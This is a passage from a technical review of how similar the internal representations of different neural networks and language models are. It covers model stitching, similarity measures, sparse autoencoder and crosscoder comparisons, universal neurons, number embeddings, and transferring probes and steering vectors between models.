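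The cosine also changes if one network stretches its representations along some direction. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) addresses this with a similarity that first makes the variance equal in all directions. It also replaces single anchor inputs with learned mixtures of inputs, and tests these mixtures on networks that weren't used to learn them.

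### Matching the task or matching the activations

There are two common ways to train the map of an ordinary stitch. Task loss matching adjusts it to make the combined network's answers as good as possible. Direct matching ignores the answers and brings the sender's representations as close as possible to the receiver's own, by minimizing

Σ ‖W f₁(x) + b − g₁(x)‖²

over a sample of inputs, where g₁(x) is the receiver's representation at the cut. This is ordinary linear regression, so it has an exact solution and needs no labels.

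Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching often worked fairly well, but it did worse than task loss matching and its accuracy collapsed at several layers. One likely reason is that direct matching prioritizes the directions with the most variance, whether or not the receiving network depends on them. When the team limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, training it on the task gave clearly better results than keeping the largest components. Ding and colleagues similarly found that small components of BERT's representations contained information that a probe relied on.

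Task loss matching gives the map more freedom, so a successful stitch does not show that the map has reproduced the receiver's own activations. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself, starting from a map that changed nothing, and then trained the map to lower CKA while keeping the network accurate. CKA between the original and stitched activations fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas their stitches between separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92. A receiver can evidently work well with activations quite unlike its own.

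Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched every layer of every sender to every layer of every receiver. A sender's layer worked well with every receiver layer at the same or an earlier relative depth, although they had expected it to work only with layers at about the same depth. For example, feeding a representation from near the end of the sender into a layer near the beginning of the receiver still gave high accuracy.

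Stitching can work from the end of a network to its beginning, even though the representations there presumably differ. Hernandez and colleagues consider two explanations. The map may need to pass on only the class of the image, or it may produce unrealistic activations that happen to trigger the right answer, which they call "hacking". They found that stitched activations were usually farther from the receiver's normal ones than activations produced by direct matching, but not by enough to settle the question.

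The two explanations are compatible. Near the end of a ten-class classifier, the representations form roughly ten clusters. In a layer with enough dimensions, an affine map can generally send ten cluster centers to any ten points. It can therefore send the "ship" cluster to activations that make the receiving network output "ship", even if no photograph of a ship would produce those activations.

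Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found good evidence that stitches trained on a task can produce activations that the receiving network would not normally produce. They trained ten ResNets and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and for each layer they trained a detector to tell normal activations from abnormal ones. Stitches trained on the task mostly produced abnormal activations, which the detectors could often separate from normal ones almost perfectly. This sometimes happened even when a layer was stitched to itself with a map that initially left its activations unchanged. Stitches fitted by directly matching activations produced normal activations whenever they gave high accuracy.

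Balogh and Jelasity also repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of whether a measure can identify the corresponding layer in another network. They added an easier test, in which the measure only has to rate each layer as most similar to itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Measure | Same layer, ResNet | Same layer, transformer | Corresponding layer in another network, ResNet | Corresponding layer, transformer |
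|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after task loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Accuracy after direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Distance left after direct matching | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Random guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

The test is somewhat harsh on task loss matching, because when nearly every stitch reaches full accuracy, tiny differences determine which layer ranks first. But for the same reason, the accuracy of such a stitch is weak evidence of which layers perform the same function.

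Direct matching did well in another comparison, modeled on Ding and colleagues' tests. Across twelve combinations of test, dataset and design, its accuracy had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with differences in what a probe could read from the representations. The range for linear CKA was 0.63 to 0.99. The Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues had favored, showed no significant correlation in one of the twelve combinations.

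Balogh and Jelasity conclude that task loss matching is still useful as evidence against similarity. If even the most permissive stitch fails, the two layers probably differ in function, provided that training would have found a good map if one existed.

### Networks that rely on different cues

Another problem is that stitching can succeed even when two networks use different information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, deliberately trained networks to differ in this way. They gave the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset colored backgrounds, so that every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. A network can classify these images by shape or by color. They trained one network on digits with random backgrounds, which forced it to use shape, and another on plain patches of color. They then stitched the color network into the shape network, using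 images in which color and digit matched. At every layer, the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

The color network might have passed on some traces of shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the shapes. This time the receiver had learned gray digits, and they trained and tested the stitch only on plain colored patches. The receiver was 99.0% accurate on its own digits, and the combined network was 100% accurate on the colors at every layer. They then replaced the sender's representations with ten random vectors, one per class, plus some noise, and this also worked. Using more complex data, they also stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one that recognizes bird songs.

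The clusters explain most of this. The map learns from the labels which activations the receiver needs for each cluster, regardless of what the clusters were originally about. The experiments with plain patches and noise also change the receiver's task, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, because it no longer has to recognize digits. The first experiment is more damaging to the earlier studies because it follows their procedure exactly.

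A successful stitch does show that the sender separates the classes in a way that an affine map can pass on, which untrained networks mostly do not. Bansal and colleagues also found that networks trained on entirely random labels were poor senders. But separating the same ten classes is a much weaker similarity than representing the same features, and the test is particularly easy for image classifiers with few classes. Predicting the next word should be a more demanding test, because the task requires far more information from the representation than which of ten labels is correct.

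Anchors probably do not solve this problem. If every 0 is on red, a network that responds to color and one that responds to shape will both represent a new red 0 as most similar to the anchors that are red 0s. Their lists of similarities will then look much alike.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a repair that uses differences between images that barely affect the sender's representation. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender represents the result almost exactly as it represents the image. They then train the stitch so that the combined network responds to each of these artificial images as the receiver does.

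Suppose the sender uses only color and the receiver only shape. The artificial counterpart of a red 0 will be red, but it may not contain a 0. If it doesn't, the receiver won't respond to it as a 0, and the map will learn to turn the sender's representation of red into the wrong response. The combined network then fails on real images. If the two networks rely on the same features, both process the counterpart as a 0, and the map learns the correct response. Training the map on the correct labels wouldn't test whether the networks use the same features, because the label is the same whatever features the receiver detects in the image.

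Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this with a receiver trained on CIFAR-10 and four senders: the receiver itself, a copy trained from another seed, a network that had learned its features without labels, and a network trained on images with an added patch of pixels whose color indicated the class. Ordinary stitching showed high similarity in the deep layers for all four. With the new method, agreement with the sender trained on the color patches quickly fell to chance, and agreement with the others declined faster the less they had in common with the receiver. The method also kept most stitches from using a pixel cue that neither network had seen in its own training.

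This is an improvement, but it may be too strict for some purposes. The artificial images are unlike anything the networks process in practice, and two networks could handle every natural photograph in the same way but respond differently to noise. That may be why even changing the seed lowered the agreement. Networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs agreed more than ordinary networks did, which suggests that ordinary networks' responses to unnatural inputs are partly accidental. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent standard of functional similarity to judge their method against, and that they tested only image classifiers.

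### The same function with a different geometry

If two networks have identical similarity matrices, a stitch between them should work, because one network's representations of the tested inputs are then a rotation or reflection of the other's, and an affine map can undo either. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) extends this to imperfect matches by proving a bound on a stitched model's error in terms of how well the two similarity matrices align. But the stitched model doesn't include the sender's second part, so it may show that the receiver can use the sender's representations, but not that the sender uses them in the same way.

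The linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, in which one function is compatible with almost any hidden geometry, are simple enough to work through by hand. Such a network computes

y = W₂W₁x,

where W₁x is the hidden representation. As in the argument for CCA, an invertible linear map can change this representation without changing any output, provided that W₂ undoes it.

A small example is a network that reads whether an animal has fur and whether it swims, and reports both. A cat is (1, 0), a trout is (0, 1) and an otter is (1, 1). If the network copies its input to two hidden units and then to the output, the otter's representation is at a distance of 1 from both the cat's and the trout's. If we multiply the weights into the first hidden unit by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10, the cat becomes (10, 0), the trout stays at (0, 1) and the otter becomes (10, 1). The otter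 is now ten times closer to the cat than to the trout, and RSA between the two versions is only 0.50, although they give the same output for every input.

Two networks can have identical hidden representations and use them differently. If only their output weights differ, one network can output the sum of two numbers and the other their difference. Every similarity measure still gives their hidden layers a perfect score, and the networks can be stitched together without a map between those layers.

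Braun and colleagues show that these are not isolated cases. They took random walks through the sets of optimal weights for a task and compared the representations along the way. When the weights were otherwise unconstrained, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether the two networks computed the same function or different ones. They also used linear regression, essentially a form of direct matching, to predict one network's representations from the other's. The fit was slightly better on average when the functions were the same, but it depended much more on which kind of solution the networks had. A good direct match is therefore weak evidence of shared function unless we know something about how the networks found their solutions.

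Training might favor solutions for which geometry does reflect function. Generalizing well to new data does not require this in their model, and neither does tolerating noise in the inputs. Tolerating noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

the sum of the squares of all hidden activations and all output weights, where X holds the inputs. For the three animals, the first network has a total of 6, close to the lowest possible value of about 5.5. The rescaled version has a total of 203. All the solutions with the lowest total have the same similarity matrix, so two networks under this pressure would arrive at the same geometry.

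Braun and colleagues found similar behavior in nonlinear networks. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 images, displayed as a picture, showed two elephants. The network still classified every training image the same way. They also changed trained networks in ways that exactly preserved their outputs, for example by adding units that don't affect the output. Most of these changes made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights.

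### Sixteen language models

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for the same separation in real language models. They tested 16 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Most of the results are averages over the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models. For each model, they found the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 in the layers before that one and 0.274 in the rest. They conclude that the models encode problems similarly but reason about them differently.

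The drop is large, with a gap of more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. CKA is inflated when layers have thousands of units and there are only a few hundred inputs, so 0.875 probably overstates the agreement. Inflation alone is less likely to explain the drop, since both sides use the same number of inputs, although the chance level can differ between layers.

But the drop is weak evidence about reasoning. Usama and Chang recorded activations only at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. A model that solves a mathematics problem in several written steps does much of its computation after that token. Late layers at the last token also prepare the first token of the answer, and models with different vocabularies and phrasing may begin the same solution differently. The fact that a probe can predict success also doesn't show that the model has made a decision.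 Elsewhere in the paper, the average CKA for deep layers is 0.917. This is hard to reconcile with 0.274, and Usama and Chang don't explain the difference.

They cite stitching as support, arguing that it works for early layers and fails for late ones. Lenc and Vedaldi did find something like this between networks trained on different data, but Bansal and colleagues could stitch networks of the same design at all layers.

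Usama and Chang also tested whether information about correctness transfers between models. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then used it to predict another model's success from that other model's activations. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% with shuffled labels. But always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so the probe added only about three points. Even that gain may have little to do with correctness, because if models fail more often at one kind of problem than another, a probe that merely recognizes the kind of problem can do better than a constant guess. A linear probe also has one weight per unit, so applying it to a model of a different width requires some conversion, which Usama and Chang do not describe.

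Usama and Chang next removed the directions that the probe relied on and counted how many answers changed. On problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% of answers changed. There were only five such problems, and so at most 70 answers, which means that about one answer changed. On problems that at least ten models had solved, an average of 5.5% changed across eight models, ranging from 3% to 7%. They take this to mean that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

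The second figure, which rests on 60 to 100 problems per model, is more informative and suggests that the models do not depend heavily on these directions. But a signal that predicts success may just reflect how difficult or familiar a problem looks, and removing that information can leave a model's answer unchanged. The directions that represent the answer itself could still be shared and essential. Testing this would require removing information about the content of the problem from both models and checking whether their answers change in the same way.

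Most surprisingly, the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Neighbor overlap, which wide layers do not inflate, was also higher on the harder problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. The difference in CKA was about the same when Usama and Chang included the two largest models, and larger among four models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests). They suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a hard problem, which makes their representations less distinctive. Attention was more evenly spread on harder problems in all six models they checked, but this is only a correlation.

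The pattern varies by subject. The gap in CKA was 0.110 for science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but only 0.007 for common sense. For mathematics it was reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must use similar ones, but acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. The results count against the simple idea that agreement between models is a sign that they are right. They do not support a general rule that models converge where they fail, because the pattern clearly reversed in one of the four subjects and the gap was near zero in another.

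Finally, Usama and Chang found that models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained models were, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. Inflation by width cannot fully explain this difference, because neighbor overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. They conclude that training makes models less similar and that the remaining similarity comes from the shared design and the statistics of the data. Kornblith and colleagues had found the opposite with image networks, where trained networks resembled each other much more than they resembled untrained ones.

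Untrained models can score high because a layer with random weights roughly preserves which of its inputs are alike. Two untrained models will therefore probably both represent prompts with many words in common as similar. Trained models have to lose some of this shared structure to represent anything else, such as which problems need the same method, so their lower score could consist partly of similarities that no untrained model has. Subtracting one score from the other cannot show whether it does. A better test would compare each trained model with an untrained one and check how much of the similarity between trained models remains after removing what word overlap alone predicts.

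## Shared features across seeds, sizes and training checkpoints

A similarity score for a whole layer does not identify which features two networks share, so researchers also break each representation into parts and look for the same parts in the other network. The parts can be single neurons (also called units) or directions that a separate algorithm finds in the activations.

### Matching single neurons

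Researchers match neurons between two networks by running the same text through both, recording every neuron's activation at every token, and correlating each neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the other network. This works even though the neurons are in a different order in each network.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, looked for matches between neurons in different networks, first one to one, then one to several, and finally group to group. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) summarizes their finding as that the networks had learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same basis vectors. This means that a group of neurons in one network carried much the same information as a group in the other, but the information was divided differently among the individual neurons.

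In 2023, Amil Dravid and colleagues reported "Rosetta neurons" in separately trained image networks. According to *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, these neurons respond to the same things in each network, such as wheels, animal faces or areas of text. These examples show that some neurons match across networks, but not that such matches are common.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how common they are in language models. They took five copies of GPT-2 medium, trained on the same data from different seeds, and recorded activations over 100 million tokens. For each neuron i in one copy, they computed

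excess(i) = average over m of [max corr(i, j) − max corr(i, j′)],

where m runs over the other four copies, j over the neurons of copy m, and j′ over random mixtures of the neurons in its layers. The mixtures carry the same information as the neurons, so a neuron gets a high score only if it matches a single neuron much better than it matches an arbitrary direction.

Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, had an excess above 0.5. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. These "universal" neurons were mostly easy to interpret. One was active after a comma, another in medical text, and a third made the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050.

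A share of 1 to 4% is low for networks with the same design and data, but they could still have many features in common. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which suggests that networks spread features over many neurons. Two networks could then have the same feature without having any neuron that corresponds to it.

### Two dictionaries for one network

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover such features. An SAE is a small network trained to reconstruct the activations h of another network:

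z = σ(W h + b), ĥ = D z + c.

The list z is much longer than h, often tens of thousands of numbers instead of several hundred, but σ and training keep nearly all of them at zero for any one token. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. The reconstruction ĥ is therefore a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

Researchers can match SAE features, like neurons, by correlating their activations over the same text. If two SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same network, researchers can also compare their features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They cannot compare directions from different networks this way without first aligning the two spaces.

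Before comparing networks, it makes sense to check whether two SAEs trained on the same network learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs received the same activations in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one to maximize average similarity, once using incoming weights and once using outgoing weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

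Only 42% of the features were shared, and the figure was 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest match in the other dictionary related to characters inside longer words.

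*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries were smaller and only the outgoing directions had to match. About 52% of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

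Deleting the unstable features worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were also more often about spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

The unstable features of different runs also lay in much the same subspace. Different sets of features can describe the same subspace, just as a location on a map can be described by its distance north and east or by its distance northeast and northwest, with neither pair of axes more correct. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Across seeds, SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature they learned for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing.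 This is close to what Li and colleagues found for neurons in 2015, and it suggests that many failed matches come from different choices of axes, not from differences in what the SAEs show the network represents. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

The type of SAE also affects how much two dictionaries agree. The table shows some of the results for the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

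| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activity | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK (keeps only the largest activations) | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

The network is the same in every row, so the range from 50% to 81% is entirely due to the tool. A high share of stable features may just mean that a certain type of SAE has strong biases. But stable features also reflect something GPT-2 learned, because the stable share collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the random network's features still scored well, so a plausible description alone is poor evidence that a feature is real.

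### Features in different language models

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used the disagreement between SAEs as a baseline for comparing networks in *Towards Universality*. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size but different design, trained on the same text. For each feature in the Pythia SAE, they found the highest correlation with any feature in the Mamba SAE over a million tokens.

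| Pythia-160M compared with | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| The same model, using SAEs from another seed | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the gap between the average similarity and 1 appeared even when both dictionaries described the same network. Changing the model's seed lowered the average by a further 0.05, and changing the design as well lowered it by only 0.02 more. The neurons of Pythia and Mamba, by contrast, showed almost no similarity. These results are good evidence that the two designs lead to many of the same features.

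However, the features with a correlation near 1 were typically simple ones, active on a single token such as a particular word or punctuation mark. Both models receive the same tokens as input, so these matches show little more than that both represent their input. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

Correlation may also be too strict a measure for complex features. Suppose two features are active on the same two of four passages, one with strengths 4, 1, 0 and 0 and the other with 1, 4, 0 and 0. Their correlation is only 0.16, even though they are active on exactly the same passages. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens when two models have features for the same broad theme, but those features respond most strongly to different examples of it.

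In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether matched features are also arranged alike, so that the features for "king" and "queen", for example, are related in the same way in both models. They paired features by correlation and then compared their directions with SVCCA and RSA. For the best pair of layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. RSA was only 0.195, though randomly paired features scored near zero. So the matched features span similar spaces, but the distances between them agree much less.

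This result covers a small part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed feature pairs about punctuation or blank space, pairs whose most activating tokens had no word in common, and features that shared a partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs, and the filtering had selected them for being alike. Similarity also varied by topic. In one comparison of Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83 for features about emotions and 0.72 for features about countries, but between two Gemma models the score for countries was not significantly better than chance.

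### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder avoids matching two dictionaries by learning a single one for both networks. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use one to find differences between models of different designs. For each stretch of text, the crosscoder takes activations from models A and B, combines them into one list of features, and reconstructs each model's activations from that list. Feature i has a direction dᵢᴬ in model A and another, dᵢᴮ, in model B. The ratio

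Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

is about 0.5 if both models use the feature equally and close to 1 if it serves only A.

Crosscoders are biased toward shared features. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature. A shared feature would reduce the error by 1 in each of the two models, while one found only in model A would reduce it by 1.5. Training will favor the shared feature because it reduces the total error by 2, even though the other would reduce A's error more. In tests on artificial data, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that crosscoders learned concepts unique to one model later than shared ones. A dictionary full of shared features is therefore weak evidence that two models have few differences.

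Their remedy is to reserve some features for each model and not use them to reconstruct the other. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with 5% of the dictionary reserved, and found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Increasing or reducing the Qwen feature turned censorship of topics sensitive in China on or off. However, reserving space creates the opposite bias, because training will fill that space even when there are no unique concepts to find. In the artificial data, this version found more of the truly unique concepts but usually raised more false alarms. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) likewise reports that many features in the reserved spaces correspond to shared concepts.

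A crosscoder also combines both models' activations before selecting features, so it does not test whether each model's activations alone would select the same ones. Dhimoila and colleagues found that they generally do not. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a common dictionary in which a single model's activations determine the active features half of the time. Their four models, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, have about a billion parameters each and split text into tokens differently.

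When applied to one model at a time, the common dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for a separate SAE per model and 57.4% for a crosscoder. For a typical token, each model activated 128 features, about 59 of which were the same in all four models. The activations of shared features correlated 1.8 times as strongly as those of features from separately trained SAEs matched afterwards.

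The training procedure explains part of this agreement, since it penalizes features that can't be used to reconstruct the other models' activations. But the language models were frozen, so training could only select structure they already shared. For all twelve ordered pairs of models, features computed from one model predicted the other's activations on new text better than the best affine map between the two did. This makes *SharedSAE* the best evidence so far that language models have more in common than separately trained SAEs show.

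The evidence that the models use these features in the same way is weaker. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each feature captures a pattern in the input and how it affects the output. Between models, the scores correlated at only 0.52 for input and 0.48 for output. They conclude that the functional alignment is partial, which fits the earlier finding that similar representations need not have the same effects.

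### Larger models and later checkpoints

The evidence on size mostly concerns what small and large models share. Lan and colleagues found that the middle layers of Pythia-70M are more similar to the middle layers of Pythia-160M than to its other layers, and they found the same pattern between two sizes of Gemma 2. But their method discards features that have no match in the other model, so it can't identify features that only the larger model has.

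Seed dependence makes it hard to tell whether larger models learn features that smaller ones lack. By Paulo and Belrose's criterion, 58% of the features in one dictionary for a Pythia layer were missing from another dictionary for the same layer. If the second dictionary had come from a smaller model, the same result might have been taken as evidence that most of the features appear only in larger models. Larger dictionaries also tend to split a general feature into several specific ones, which can look like new concepts. A convincing test would need several SAEs per model and would count a feature as new only if it reappears across the large model's dictionaries and is missing from all of the small model's.

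Changes during training are easier to study in neurons than in SAE features, because no SAE has to be trained at each checkpoint. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied Gurnee and colleagues' test to public checkpoints of five GPT-2 small models, saved a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. The share of universal neurons at these three points was 4.74%, 5.56% and 5.71%. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers over 90% were.

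Most of the universal neurons had thus formed before the first checkpoint, and the study covers how they settle after emerging. The share of neurons counted as universal also depends on the threshold. At the last checkpoint, requiring an excess of 0.4 instead of 0.5 raises the share to 11.33%, and requiring 0.6 lowers it to 2.41%.

Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off all the others had very little effect. If this is right, the models could do without about 94% of the neurons tested, a result surprising enough to need replication.

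### How language models represent numbers

A study of a single kind of concept can test much more precisely what networks share. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, which are the vectors that a model assigns to these tokens before any further processing. With e(n) as the embedding of n and N as the count of numbers, they computed the Fourier transform

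F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn),

which is large at ν = 1/T if the embeddings have a pattern that repeats every T numbers. A pattern with period 2 distinguishes even numbers from odd ones, and one with period 10 follows the last digit.

Every system examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The systems included transformers, models of other designs and older methods that assign one fixed vector to each word. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same peaks.

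Fu and colleagues tested whether the patterns were usable by training linear probes to predict the remainder when n is divided by T from the embedding of n. With a 300-million-parameter transformer, the probe identified the last digit about 87% of the time. With an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, the probe did no better than guessing, even though the LSTM was trained on the same text and had a larger peak at period 10.

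For example, if the numbers 0 to 9 lie on a line in order, one unit apart, the odd numbers are on average one unit to the right of the even ones, which produces a peak at period 2. But odd and even numbers alternate along the line, so no single cutoff separates them. If the even numbers instead lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the odd ones at 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, the difference between the averages is still 1 and the peak is exactly as high, but a cutoff at 0.7 separates the two groups perfectly. Fu and colleagues prove in general that a probe cannot work without a peak, but that a probe may barely beat guessing however high the peak is.

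They then trained the transformer on altered text. The peaks remained in every case, but the probe's accuracy did not.

| Change to the training text | Last digit identified (approximate) |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| At most eight numbers in each passage | 79% |
| At most one number in each passage | 50% |
| Numbers exchanged between passages | 36% |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with frequencies kept | 10% (chance) |

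The peaks therefore require only information about how often each number occurs, while usable classes also require the surrounding words and numbers. The network's design matters too, since the LSTM acquired separable classes once Fu and colleagues gave it residual connections, which let information skip layers. In existing language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes identified a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly. The peaks and the probe's accuracy both rose gradually during training.

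Models trained only on addition gave a different result. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the models processed them in groups of three digits. Adding the groups 417 and 806 gives 223 with 1 to carry, so each group of the answer is a remainder after division by 1,000. Models trained with two different optimizers all developed the same peaks, and probes for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect on all of them. When the numbers and their sums had at most three digits, nothing had to be carried from one group to the next, and the representations varied with the optimizer and even with the random seed. With one of the optimizers, the model learned to add new pairs of numbers from only one of the two seeds.

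## Transferring probes, steering vectors and feature dictionaries between models

Training a probe takes labelled examples, and training a good SAE takes a lot of compute. If two language models represent sentiment or languages in similar ways, researchers should be able to do this work on one model and convert the result for the other. Such conversions also test convergence, because the converted tool has to work in a model it was not made for.

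### Converting a tool with two maps

The procedure starts like a stitch fitted by direct matching. Researchers run the same text through a source model A and a target model B and fit an affine map between one layer of each, in both directions:

h_B ≈ U h_A + u, h_A ≈ V h_B + v.

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' representations of the same token, U and V are matrices, and u and v are constant shifts. The text need not involve the concept of interest.

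A linear probe on A computes a score w·h_A + k. To use it on B, one translates B's activations into A's space and then applies the probe:

w·(V h_B + v) + k = (Vᵀw)·h_B + (w·v + k),

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns exchanged. The result is an ordinary probe on B with the direction Vᵀw.

A steering vector s is a change in A's activations, so it transfers through the other map, which translates A's activations into B's. Adding s to h_A changes the translated activation from U h_A + u to U h_A + U s + u. The shift u cancels in the difference, so the steering vector for B is U s.

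Transferring a probe with the rule for steering vectors can ruin it. Suppose model A represents two quantities as (x, y) and model B represents them as (10x, y). A probe with direction (1, 1) reads x + y in A. The correct probe in B is (0.1, 1), which also reads x + y. The steering-vector rule would instead give (10, 1), which reads 100x + y, almost entirely x. The two rules agree only when the map between the models is a rotation or reflection.

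An SAE needs both maps, because it reads activations and also writes a reconstruction. In the notation used earlier, the SAE on A computes z = σ(W h_A + b) and ĥ_A = D z + c. For an activation from B, one translates it into A's space, applies the SAE, and translates the reconstruction back:

z = σ(W(V h_B + v) + b) = σ((WV) h_B + (Wv + b)),

ĥ_B = U(D z + c) + u = (UD) z + (Uc + u).

This is again an SAE, now on B, with the weights

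W′ = WV, b′ = Wv + b, D′ = UD, c′ = Uc + u.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues derived these formulas in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). They trained the two maps together, with a penalty for failing to invert each other, because the new SAE can reconstruct B's activations only if mapping them into A's space and back preserves them. When B is larger than A, some loss is unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers per layer and Gemma 2 9B with 3,584, so the transferred features can span at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions.

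### Small and large models from one family

Chen and colleagues transferred features within three pairs of models. The stitching columns in the table show how much next-token loss (the average negative log probability a model assigns to the actual next token) rises relative to the model that finishes the computation. The last two columns show the share of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained.

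| Pair | Stitching small into large | Stitching large into small | Original SAE on the small model | Transferred SAE on the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | +27% | +17% | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | +11% | +9.1% | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | +39% | +8.3% | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The 39% means that the stitched model typically gives the correct next token about two fifths of the probability that Gemma 2 9B gives it, which is a large drop. Chen and colleagues suggest that the weaker model limits the result. That explanation fits GPT-2, where the stitched model's loss of 3.08 is almost the same as the small model's own 3.07, but not Gemma, where the stitched model's loss of 3.28 is much worse than the 2B model's own 2.52.

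When Chen and colleagues mapped the Gemma 2B model's activations into the 9B model's space and back, the 2B model's loss rose by less than 1%. The mapped activations therefore still contain nearly all the information the 2B model uses, but the later layers of the 9B model cannot fully use it in that form.

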